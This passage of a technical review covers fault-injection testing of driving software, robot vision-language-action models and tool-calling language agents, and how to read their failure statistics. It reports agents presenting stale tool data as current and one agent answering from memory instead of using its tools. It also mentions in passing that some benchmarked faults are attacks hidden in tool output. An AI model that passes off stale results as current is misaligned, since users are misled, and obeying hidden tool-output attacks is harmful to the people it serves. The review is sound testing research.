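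The two numbers come from different sets of faults, however. The random campaigns included 2,400 runs with one or two flipped bits in a GPU instruction, a much milder fault than full throttle. They used Nvidia's driving software as well as Apollo. The three urban scenarios had 7,200 frames and thus 295,200 possible single faults, and the 460 confirmed ones are 0.16% of these. If all 5,000 random runs had drawn from this pool, about eight should have ended in a hazard. Part of the gap between 561 and zero must therefore come from the choice of faults. In other campaigns, the team held one output at a fixed wrong value for many frames, and a few runs became hazardous, including one with 30 consecutive frames of full throttle.

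The team compiled the list of 561 faults by looking for harm, so the count doesn't show how often any of them occurs. The simulator confirmed 82% of them, which measures the quality of the Bayesian network's predictions. If engineers knew the probability of each of the 460 confirmed faults, they could add these up to get a lower bound on the risk from single faults in these scenarios. The actual risk could be higher because the network may have missed critical faults, and nobody simulated the ones it rejected.

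The list of critical faults is more useful as a guide to weak points. All of them fell within 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when Apollo first detected a pedestrian or began to brake. The scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane had no critical faults. Throttle values accounted for 24% of the critical faults, and the obstacle class that Apollo derives from its combined sensor data accounted for 15%.

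### What a series of safe runs proves

A series of runs without a failure does limit the failure rate, if the runs are independent and come from the distribution of interest. If each run fails with probability p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky series would still have a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

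None of the 2,400 GPU injections led to a hazard, so the bound is 3/2,400, or one failure in 800 injected faults. This bound applies only to the three simulated motorway scenarios and to flipped bits, which are milder than the errors that neutron beams cause. Repeating an identical run in a deterministic simulator would not increase n.

A tester needs three million runs without a hazard to show that fewer than one fault in a million leads to one. In DriveFI, a run with Apollo took about nine minutes, so three million runs would take one simulator about 51 years.

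### Feedback-guided fuzzing of Apollo

Fuzzing feeds a program many altered inputs to find those that make it misbehave. Feedback-guided fuzzing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next inputs. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a fuzzer for cars that combine cameras and LiDAR. In these cars, one sensor can compensate for the other, so results for a camera-only system do not apply.

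The fuzzer simulates 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults, and it can vary the parameters of each. Some faults come from damage, such as a broken lens or a LiDAR knocked out of alignment by a bumpy road. Others come from the surroundings, such as mud on the lens or beams from another car's LiDAR. The parameters for rain on the lens include the length, angle and transparency of the streaks. Pixels inside a streak become a mixture of their original value and random noise, while the rest stay the same. Rotating the LiDAR turns the whole point cloud, so a rotation of two degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away by about one metre.

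Several sensors rarely fail at the same time unless the faults have a common cause. Tian and colleagues therefore injected mostly single faults, and combined them only where one condition would affect both sensors, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and saturates the LiDAR.

The FADE study generated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault. FADE first runs the scenario without the fault and continues only if nothing goes wrong. This excludes collisions that would have happened without the fault. It then tries four random versions of the fault and gives each two scores: how much closer the car came to a collision than in the fault-free run, and how far it strayed from the fault-free path. A genetic algorithm keeps the best versions, recombines and slightly alters them, and tests the results. It stops when the best four stay the same for three generations. Safety violations include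 collisions, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

The table gives the average number of violations over ten repetitions. The figures appear to count scenarios out of 100.

| Camera fault | Violations | Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | White balance shift | 9.4 | Rotated | 95.0 |
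| Colour noise | 33.3 | Ice on lens | 2.7 | Displaced | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Dust on lens | 1.8 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rotated | 0.6 | Rain, snow or mud on cover | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Displaced | 0.6 | Beams from other cars | 78.6 |
| Mud spots on lens | 24.9 | Brightness change | 0.5 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on lens | 22.6 | Dirt inside | 0.4 | Lost beams | 60.8 |
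| Raindrops on lens | 10.2 | Mist on lens | 0.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |

Even the mildest LiDAR fault caused more violations than the worst camera fault. Apollo takes distances from the LiDAR and uses the camera mainly to classify objects, so it can correct for a slightly rotated camera but not for a rotated LiDAR. The white balance shift made Apollo misread traffic lights. With a reddish tint, it took a green light for red and stopped, and with a yellowish tint, it took a yellow light for green and drove on.

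Some of the explanations go further than the tests can support. Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo tolerates an ageing LiDAR fairly well because it can gradually adjust how much weight it gives the sensor, but a test within one short scenario cannot show an adjustment over months. The violation counts also depend on how severe the simulated faults are. Rain on both the lens and the LiDAR caused 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 for rain, snow or mud on the LiDAR alone. Adding a camera fault should not make the car safer, so the two tests presumably used different amounts of contamination. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their parameter ranges could affect the results.

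With the same number of runs, random sampling of parameters found fewer violations than the genetic algorithm for most faults. It still identified every type of LiDAR fault that could cause harm, so it may be enough for a tester who only wants to know which sensor faults are dangerous.

Tian and colleagues then tested five kinds of fault on a physical car running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, rotated the LiDAR, moved it, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. For each fault, they picked ten violations from the simulations and rebuilt the scenarios with cardboard boxes in place of vehicles and pedestrians. They repeated this selection five times. On average, the violation occurred again in 60% of cases for the covered lens, 62% for the confetti, 80% for the displaced LiDAR, 82% for the rotated LiDAR and 92% for the strong light.

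These percentages measure how often a simulated violation turned out to be real, but not how many real violations the simulator missed, because every case came from the list of simulated violations. No physical test checked the reassuring findings that Apollo copes with a rotated camera, dust and mist, or the findings on traffic lights and LiDAR ageing.

### Searching for likely failures

FADE's algorithm rewards dangerous faults whether or not they are likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) instead describes a search for the most likely way a system can fail, using an aircraft collision-avoidance system as the example. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to LiDAR perception in rain.

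The search starts from a nuScenes recording made in clear weather. At each time step, the learning program chooses a disturbance from a physical model of rain, which removes points from the point cloud, adds errors to distances or creates false reflections. The perception software then processes the altered cloud. It fails if it loses a vehicle, places it more than two metres from its true position, or predicts its final position with an error of more than 15 metres. The learning program receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as its reward, and a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

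In heavy rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, the search found failures in 51.2% of 123 recordings, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. In a separate demonstration with a simpler disturbance, the search removed 15 points from the front of one car. The software then perceived the car as facing almost the opposite way and predicted that it would drive in that direction.

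The test was open-loop, so these failures are wrong estimates, not collisions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the method tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, and to find situations that no driver could have survived. They reduced both problems by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

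### Recovering a rate from a biased search

A guided search produces failures far more often than normal use does. If the tester knows by how much the search favours each disturbance, importance weights can correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of disturbance x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

**P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x)**, summed over the runs that failed, out of n runs in total.

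The correction works because the test produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight and leaves p(x).

Suppose the LiDAR receives 20 points from the car ahead, rain removes each point independently with probability 0.1, and the software fails to detect the car if at least 10 points are missing. (Delecki and colleagues used the same removal probability in their demonstration, but the other numbers are invented.) The failure probability is about 7 in a million, so a tester would need about 420,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

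The tester now removes each point with probability 0.5, and about 59% of runs fail. A failure with exactly 10 missing points has the weight (0.1/0.5)¹⁰ × (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or 0.000037. Each further missing point divides the weight by nine. In 1,000 runs, about 176 failures have 10 missing points and 160 have 11, and the weights of all failures add up to about 0.0071. Dividing by 1,000 again gives a failure probability of 7 in a million, but with far fewer runs.

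This requires the tester to know both probabilities and the test to be able to produce every disturbance that causes a failure. DriveFI's selection does not meet the second condition, because faults that the Bayesian network rejects are never simulated. In FADE, the probability of trying a fault depends on all the earlier runs, and nobody has stated how likely each fault is on the road. Perception error models are better suited to this because they assign a probability to each error. Piazzoni and colleagues mention a study by Innes and Ramamoorthy that used such models to estimate rare failures of automatic emergency braking.

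### Harmful errors that random noise misses

Random tests of a planner can also miss failures that lie very close to inputs it handles well. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues fitted a perception error model to a modern detector and tuned two driving systems until 100 random samples in each of five scenarios caused no collision. They then searched for the smallest perception errors that would cause a collision. The search first hides a vehicle from the planner just long enough to produce a collision. It then restores detections and adds small position errors, keeping a change only if the collision still occurs and the standard perception score improves.

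In a left turn, the planner caused a collision after one missed detection among 390 and an average position error of six centimetres in the others. Most of the harmful sequences scored better than 99% of the detector's results on real recordings. The errors were harmful because they clustered at moments when the car was close to another vehicle. Disrupting the planner while the car followed another in the same lane took many more missed detections.

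Sadeghi and colleagues then added random changes to the harmful sequences. The share that still caused a collision dropped quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. The harmful sequences were therefore fairly isolated among harmless ones of similar quality, and random noise around a correct object list is unlikely to produce them. The team had used the 100 safe samples for tuning, so they were not an independent test. Even if they had been, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 3% per scenario.

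The error model rated these sequences as quite likely, but this likelihood is a probability density, so a high value does not mean that collisions are common. Adult heights, for example, are densest near the average, yet hardly anyone is exactly average to the nanometre. Calculating the probability of a collision requires adding up the density over all the regions that lead to one, which Sadeghi and colleagues say is not possible in practice. There may be a great many of these regions, even if each is tiny.

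FADE would rarely report a collision that depends on one missed detection at the right moment, because it attributes violations in a scenario to a fault only if more than five versions of that fault cause a violation. The physical tests are selective in the same way, since nobody can place paper and confetti exactly as in the simulation. The violations that recurred on the real car must therefore have been insensitive to small differences.

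## Camera and joint faults in robots run by vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. A VLA has no object list for a tester to corrupt, so testers alter the images it receives, the commands it sends, or the robot body that carries them out. Counting collisions, as the driving tests did, is not enough to tell a harmless failure from a dangerous one, because a robot arm has to touch things to do its job.

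### What the model receives

In their blackout-and-freeze study, Suh and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. Each controlled a simulated Franka Panda arm in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks. The models can receive four inputs:

- the scene camera's image, which shows the table and the arm from outside;
- the wrist camera's image, which moves with the gripper and shows what lies in front of it;
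- the instruction, such as a request to put a certain bowl on a plate;
- proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions, which the simulation supplies as the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of its two fingers.

The output is a series of commands, each with three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The arm carries out 20 commands per second. π0.5 takes in new images after every five commands (four times a second), and GR00T does so after every eight.

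Not every VLA uses proprioception, and earlier research had found that relying on it can weaken what a model learns from images. Suh and colleagues therefore trained each model once with it and once without. π0.5 receives proprioceptive readings as text in its prompt, while GR00T receives them as separately encoded features. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) reports that where these readings enter a model affects whether they change its internal representation of the images. The two designs may therefore react differently to the same fault.

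The wrist camera has more influence on the arm than the scene camera, especially close to the target. Suh and colleagues shifted the target by three centimetres in one of π0.5's camera views and compared the resulting command with the one it gave when both views showed the shift. With the gripper less than 6 centimetres from the target, shifting the wrist view alone produced 87% of the full change in movement, and shifting the scene view alone produced 3%. At 24 to 40 centimetres, the wrist view produced 61% and the scene view 38%.

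### Black images and frozen images

The main experiment blacked out or froze one camera and left the other inputs intact. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the fault was present from the start and the models had proprioception. Each figure comes from 450 simulated episodes.

| Model | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
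| π0.5 | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| GR00T | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

For one of the three groups of tasks, with 150 episodes per condition, the team also measured what the arm did to its surroundings and to itself. These are the results for π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start:

| Measure | No fault | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
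| Another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Force above 100 newtons for five steps in a row | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Share of steps in contact with something other than the target or table | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |

This comparison is slightly biased against frozen images, because all the frozen episodes failed, and a failed episode runs until the time limit, which gives the arm longer to hit something. GR00T without proprioception gives a cleaner comparison, because it failed every task under both wrist-camera faults. Sustained high force was still more common with a frozen image (33.3% of episodes) than with a black one (0.0%), as was excessive joint speed (90.0% compared with 18.0%).

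A stale image can do more harm than a missing one because the model may act on it as if it were current. If the image freezes while the gripper is far from the bowl, it still shows that distance after the arm arrives. The model learned to approach the bowl when it receives such an image, so it may keep commanding an approach and push the arm into whatever is there. A black image gives no false position, and the scene camera and proprioception are still up to date.

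The commands fit this explanation, although Suh and colleagues did not trace the cause inside the models. They scored the direction of each command against a fault-free run, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 had a median score of 1.00 in the first second but −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds. With a black image, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.74. The average movement command was about the same size under both faults, so the black image did not protect the surroundings by making the arm move less.

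Which camera matters depends on when the fault begins. When it began just after the gripper had closed, π0.5 completed 69.3% of tasks with a frozen wrist image but only 6.7% with a frozen scene image. A held object stays in roughly the same place in the wrist view while the arm carries it, so an old wrist image may remain nearly correct, but an old scene image still shows the arm at the pick-up point.

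The effect of a delay also depends on how far objects move during it. *Alpha* (2026) tested robot manipulation directed by language models and gave the system an outdated block position that was wrong by 2.5 centimetres. The gripper opened to 8 centimetres, and both planners grasped the block in all 15 trials. The testers had requested delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the software had stored only half a second of history, so the longer delays never took place. A fault model should therefore record both the requested delay and the delay the injector achieved.

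*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a larger set of tests covering six models and about 196,000 simulated episodes, also shows that camera faults are severe, but their ranking is less clear. Success for π0.5 fell from 97.2% to 20.5% with stale images and to 22.7% with one camera view missing. Two of the three models that also predict how the scene will develop did better with stale images than with a missing view. Each category averages faults of several kinds and strengths, and the benchmark scores only task success, so its results can't confirm or contradict the differences in force and contact.

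### Dropped objects and proprioception

Black images can be worse once the robot is holding something. Suh and colleagues counted a drop when both fingers lost contact with a lifted object and it then fell more than five centimetres in a tenth of a second. These are the drops in 150 episodes when a wrist-camera fault began after the gripper had closed:

| Model | Proprioception | Black | Frozen |
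|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 6 | 3 |
| GR00T | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| π0.5 | No | 43 | 10 |
| GR00T | No | 64 | 10 |

If the image freezes after the grasp, it still shows closed fingers, which is a reason to keep them closed. A black image gives the model no information about the grasp, and without proprioception the model has no finger positions either. In the tests with black images from the start, the models switched between opening and closing the gripper more often than usual. *WARP-VLA* (2026), which deals with displaced wrist cameras, also reports grippers that opened too early and suggests that a poor view of the gripper may contribute.

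With proprioception, the differences are too small to rely on, because the 95% interval for GR00T includes zero and the one for π0.5 touches it. The scene camera gave the opposite order, with 8 drops under freezing and 3 under blackout for π0.5, and 7 and 4 for GR00T. These counts are also small, and the order reversed again for π0.5 without proprioception, with 3 drops under freezing and 14 under blackout. Only the increase in drops under wrist blackout without proprioception is well supported.

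Suh and colleagues tested which visual information proprioception can replace by hiding either parts of the robot or the objects from one camera. Hiding the arm and the palm of the gripper from the scene camera reduced π0.5's success rate to 18.7% without proprioception, but only to 63.3% with it. Hiding the objects from the wrist camera reduced the rate to 2.7% with or without proprioception, which gives the model the position of the arm but not of the objects. Proprioception still reduced unwanted contact in that test from 12.6% to 9.5% of steps. But when the wrist image was frozen from the start, proprioception increased π0.5's unwanted contact.

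### Trials on physical robots

Suh and colleagues then had π0.5 put a block in a bowl with a real WidowX arm. They ran ten trials per condition, with any fault present from the start. When the model received proprioception, it succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image, and none with a black or frozen wrist image. Without proprioception, it also failed every trial with a black or frozen scene image.

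The wrist camera was therefore important on hardware too. The evidence that freezing is worse than blackout is weaker, because if the two scene faults were equally harmful, a gap at least as large as nine against five would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

In simulation, frozen images drove joints close to the end of their range far more often than black images did, but the real arm did not always show this pattern. The real arm's controller clipped large commands and kept joints inside soft limits. On the real arm, the team also measured the smallest distance to a limit instead of counting episodes that crossed a threshold. These differences could explain the disagreement, as could inaccuracies in the simulated motion.

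*LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 trials on a real Franka arm with two models and two tasks. Missing camera views were harmful for both models on both tasks, while the effect of stale images varied with the task and the model.

### Mitigations that raise success and contact

Suh and colleagues tried two ways to make the models more tolerant of camera faults. In the first, they retrained π0.5 with one camera blacked out in 20% of the training samples. Training with a black scene image raised the success rate from 22.0% to 94.0% when the scene image was blacked out, and from 2.7% to 53.0% when it was frozen. Training with a black wrist image raised the success rate from 0.0% to 30.0% when the wrist image was frozen, but the same training barely helped GR00T with that fault.

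Blackout training had mixed physical effects. After scene-blackout training, a frozen scene image led to disturbed objects in 6.0% of episodes, down from 25.3%. For π0.5 without proprioception, wrist-blackout training made excessive joint speeds much rarer when the wrist image froze, but unwanted contact rose from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps, and the model still completed no tasks.

The second method needs no retraining. A VLA converts each image into sets of numbers called embeddings. Suh and colleagues replaced the faulty camera's embeddings with the average of its embeddings over normal images. For π0.5 with a black scene image, the success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes with a disturbed object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the model treats the average as a valid image and acts more readily on it, even though the average contains no information about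 the current scene. When images were frozen from the start, the replacement removed misleading information and reduced both disturbance and unwanted contact.

The replacement can also reduce success, which fell from 115 to 76 of 150 episodes when a wrist-camera blackout began around the time of the grasp. The detector that triggers the replacement responds only to a completely black image or an exact repeat. It could therefore miss a hand over the lens, which may let in some light, and would miss a deliberate replay of a moving recording, because the image keeps changing.

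### Faults in the command and faults in the body

In all these tests the model received a wrong image, but the arm worked properly. A robot can also fail after the model has chosen its movement. Testers often simulate this by altering the model's command to the arm. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a test of 17 disturbances on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Each number in a command ranges from −1 to 1. Random errors of up to 0.04 reduced the success rate from 96.0% to 63.5%, but a constant error of 0.03 reduced it to 23.0%. The constant error did more harm because it pushed the arm the same way at every step, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many steps.

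Guo and colleagues conclude that commands are more fragile than images or instructions, but this depends on how they compare the disturbances. They express each as a percentage of the largest possible value, though a 5% change in a pixel's brightness is hardly comparable to a 5% change in a movement. In their results, setting a tenth of the pixels to extreme values reduced success to 20.8%, lower than any command fault did.

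After the model was trained on the command errors that disrupted it most, along with altered images and instructions, its average success over the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. With the constant command error, success rose to 42.3%.

A worn or stuck joint is a different kind of fault, because the command is correct but the robot carries it out wrongly. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) impaired one joint of the simulated Franka arm at a time by locking it, narrowing its range or increasing its friction. The table gives success rates for π0.5, which completed 96.6% of the tasks when the arm had no fault.

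| Joint, numbered from the base | Locked | Friction multiplied by 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 67.7% |

The damage depends on how much a task uses the joint and how far that joint moves the gripper. Joint 1 raises and lowers the arm, so locking it makes many tasks physically impossible. Jo and colleagues argue that impossible tasks cannot explain the whole loss, since added friction leaves every position within reach. But for most joints, friction and locking gave very similar results. The added friction may have held these joints still, in which case the friction test adds little evidence for the argument.

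Another of their experiments supports it better. They locked a joint for varying numbers of steps, then released it and let the model continue with a working arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model completed the task. The fault had moved the arm into positions the model could not recover from, much as a frozen image does.

Jo and colleagues also applied the RobustVLA training to π0.5 and found that training against wrong commands did not help with faulty joints. With a locked joint, average success was 47.5%, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary model. At the highest friction it was 52.9%, compared with 55.1%. Jo and colleagues have a competing method, though, and they reproduced the training on a newer model than the one Guo and colleagues mainly used. The competing method estimates from recent joint movements which joint is faulty and corrects the commands. It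 raised success with a locked joint to 55.2%. On a real WidowX arm with joint 4 or 5 locked, π0.5 failed every trial without the correction and succeeded in most with it. Locking those joints had caused the least harm in simulation, so the ranking of joints may not carry over to another arm and task.

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, explain why random noise added to a command, which is independent of the arm's movement and pose, is a poor model of wear. Worn gears have a gap between their teeth. When a joint reverses, the motor turns through the gap before the arm moves, so the error depends on the previous direction of movement. Friction depends on speed, and the effect of a heavy load depends on the arm's pose.

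Their remedy trains the model to correct for the difference between the commanded and the measured movement. If the model commands 10 millimetres and the arm moves 8, the error is −2, and the method trains the model towards a command of 12. On two physical arms with different histories of use, this raised average success by more than 30 percentage points. However, the measurement comes from proprioception, which can also be faulty. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) includes a fault in which the arm moves correctly but the model receives a wrong report of its position. A correction based on such a report could introduce an error that the arm did not have.

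A fault's name does not always show where the tester injected it. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) explains that its "joint lock" is a position command that stops changing, and that the joint itself can still move. All these methods try to keep a damaged robot working, whereas the usual practice, according to *CAPABLE* (2026), is to stop it once a fault is detected.

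### What a success rate hides

A success rate does not distinguish a failure in which the arm stops above the table from one in which it presses into the table. It also does not show harm done during successful runs. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the real WidowX arm touched something it should not have. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that models with almost perfect success on LIBERO still score differently on safety, partly because the tasks' definitions of success often ignore force, tilted objects and displaced neighbouring objects.

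The physical measures also have weaknesses. *SafeVLA-Bench* notes that the simulator smooths brief impacts and that violation rates depend on the tester's thresholds. Suh and colleagues sampled forces 20 times a second and did not record which surfaces were touching, so some of the high forces may come from the robot pressing against itself. The 36.0% is a rate of hard contact in a simulator, and no one has converted it into a risk of injury.

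Fault injection is supposed to estimate the probability of failure given a fault, and that probability also depends on how failure is measured. With a wrist-camera fault from the start, π0.5 fails to complete the task in 78.7% of episodes if the image is black and 100% if it is frozen, so freezing appears about 1.3 times as bad. If failure means sustained high force, it occurs in none of 150 episodes with a black image and 54 of 150 with a frozen one. Even if the true rate for the black image were 2%, roughly the upper bound for 150 independent episodes without an event, this failure would be 18 times as likely with a frozen image. Jo and colleagues measured only task success, so their results do not show whether an arm with a locked joint stops harmlessly or hits something.

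## Faults in the tool results and messages of language agents

Testers can miscount the failures of language agents as easily as those of robot arms. When a booking agent tells a customer that a flight has changed, the message is the same whether or not the airline's records changed. An agent's calls determine which evidence it receives, so testers need to know both whether it went wrong and what it had seen by then.

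### Explicit and silent faults

The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* acts as a tool server to the agent and as an agent to the real server, so testers can add it without changing either. It can alter results, return an error without contacting the tool, delay a call for a set time or block it forever. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes an injector whose rules specify the agent, the phase of work and the boundary at which a fault applies. This injector also labels each affected step in the log, so a tester can compare a faulted run with a clean run of the same task.

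Explicit faults come with an error signal and silent faults do not, though some cases lie in between:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Error signal |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout message | Yes |
| Server error, refused permission or rate limit | An error message | Yes |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool does not exist | Yes |
| Renamed or missing field | A result in an unexpected form | Only the changed form |
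| Stale value | A value that used to be correct | None |
| Wrong value or irrelevant answer | A well-formed result | None |
| Empty result | A valid answer with nothing in it | None |
| False acknowledgement | "Success" for a change that did not happen | None |

*AgentCheck* isolates a single fault by comparing a clean run with a faulted one. It records every tool response in the clean run, then replays those responses in the faulted run with exactly one changed. Any call the agent makes in the faulted run that was not in the clean run goes to the live tool.

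### Announced failures and unannounced ones

*AgentCheck* has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The table omits four of these types, which are attacks hidden in tool output or tool descriptions. An agent passes a timeout scenario if it reports the problem and does not invent a result, and a stale-data scenario if it warns that the value may be out of date. The totals are sums of the published scores.

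| Agent's model | Timeout, server error or refused permission (of 30) | Changed fields (of 10) | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 10 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first control program | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second control program | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| All five | 134 of 150 (89%) | 50 of 50 | 95 of 200 (48%) |

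In one stale-data scenario, the user asks for India's most recent population figure. The injector replaces the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's response still contains a field with the year 2011, but three of the five agents presented the old number as current.

Some of the gap between 89% and 48% may come from the scenarios. *AgentCheck* adapts most of its tool-failure scenarios from an earlier benchmark but uses its own for defective data, so the two groups may differ in difficulty as well as in whether the fault is visible. The paper therefore calls the finding a hypothesis. Scores also vary between runs. The Llama agent passed eight of ten server-error scenarios in the main comparison but five of ten in a later baseline run without any mitigation, so a difference of two or three scenarios means little.

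*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found no such gap. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and it checks the final state of the records instead of the agent's reply. In separate tests, Gupta injected one kind of fault at a time, with 80 runs for each. Agents completed the task in 79 runs with timeouts (98.75%), 78 with partial responses (97.5%), 77 with a mixture of faults (96.25%) and 75 with rate limits (93.75%). Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but if timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a gap of four runs or more would still arise by chance about one time in five.

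The high success rates also include many runs without any faults. Each tool call had a 17.5% chance of a fault at the setting Gupta used. Scheduling tasks took 2.1 calls on average and travel tasks 5.4, so only about a third of scheduling runs and two thirds of travel runs would have contained a fault. Every scenario in *AgentCheck* contains a fault.

Gupta also reworded the instructions in ways people ordinarily would, for example by adding irrelevant details or having the user correct a request midway. The success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, a larger drop than any single kind of tool fault caused in this benchmark.

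### When a retry helps

*AgentCheck* tests several repairs on the Llama agent, which had the lowest score. A program that automatically repeats failed calls raised passes out of ten from three to ten for timeouts, from five to ten for server errors and from three to ten for refused permissions. It did not help with stale data, where passes went from four to three, because nothing in a stale response triggers a retry.

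Repeating a call gets past an injected permission refusal because the injector alters only one call, so the second attempt receives the genuine response. A real permission problem usually lasts until someone changes the settings. Whether a retry appears to work therefore depends on the duration set in the fault model.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* provides some evidence on how long tool faults last. It used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Two researchers checked 117 of the threads by hand and agreed closely with each other. Of the 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone intervened. Explicit errors made up 71.2%, wrong or malformed content without an error message 19.1%, and delays or missing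 responses 9.7%.

These figures are shares of reported problems, not rates of failure in use. As the paper acknowledges, people report persistent faults that they can reproduce. Silent faults are probably even more under-represented, because people can't report a wrong value they didn't notice.

The researchers then injected faults in these proportions into agents working on 25 tasks. They used two models and three agent frameworks, the programs that run the model in a loop with its tools. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times with faults and three times under each of two fault-free conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model graded the results. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but 88% to 97% of the faulted runs, depending on the model and framework, still finished without a crash or a timeout.

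Explicit errors look harmless in one study and severe in the other, mostly because the studies measure different things. In *AgentCheck*, an agent passes if it admits that a tool has failed. In the protocol study, about two thirds of the selected faults were permanent explicit errors. An agent whose only suitable tool never works cannot complete the task, even if it reports the problem honestly. The drop of 60% therefore reflects both poor handling of faults and tasks that had become impossible.

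The grading could also reward agents for ignoring their tools. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. About 6% of the faulted runs followed this pattern. When the researchers stopped giving credit for such answers, the drop in task fulfilment grew from 58% to 63%.

### Lost confirmations and repeated actions

Retrying is fairly safe when a tool only looks something up, but riskier when the tool changes a record, because a timeout does not show whether the change took place. If the airline's system has already charged a card and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may charge it again. *AgentCheck* would not reveal this, because its criteria for timeouts concern what the agent reports, not how often an action took effect.

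Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, counted the effects themselves. The experiment sent actions to a local database that stood in for a ticket system, interrupted them at chosen points and checked what the database had recorded. The most protected configuration had three safeguards that matter here:

- It wrote each intended action in a ledger before sending it.
- It gave each action a fixed identifier, and the database ignored a second request with the same identifier. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.
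- After a failure it asked the database whether the action had taken effect. Xu calls this reconciliation.

In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler configurations each produced repeated effects 117 times, while the full configuration produced none. When Xu switched off reconciliation but kept the ledger and the identifiers, again no action took effect twice. But in all 100 trials in which the crash came just after the action, the system could not determine whether the action had happened. Preventing duplicates is therefore a separate task from finding out whether an action happened, and an agent that has to answer a customer needs to do both.

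How often a retry caused a repeat depended on the operation. When the response was lost or late, the simpler configurations repeated every alert addition and ticket update. They never repeated a change of case status, because the database accepted the change only if the case still had its previous status, and so rejected the second attempt. Repeated effects are not always harmful, since repeating a ticket update may leave the same final value.

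The protection reduced speed, with the full configuration handling about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest on both Windows and Linux. The full configuration also did not mark an action as finished without a stored record of it, so when Xu caused record storage to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

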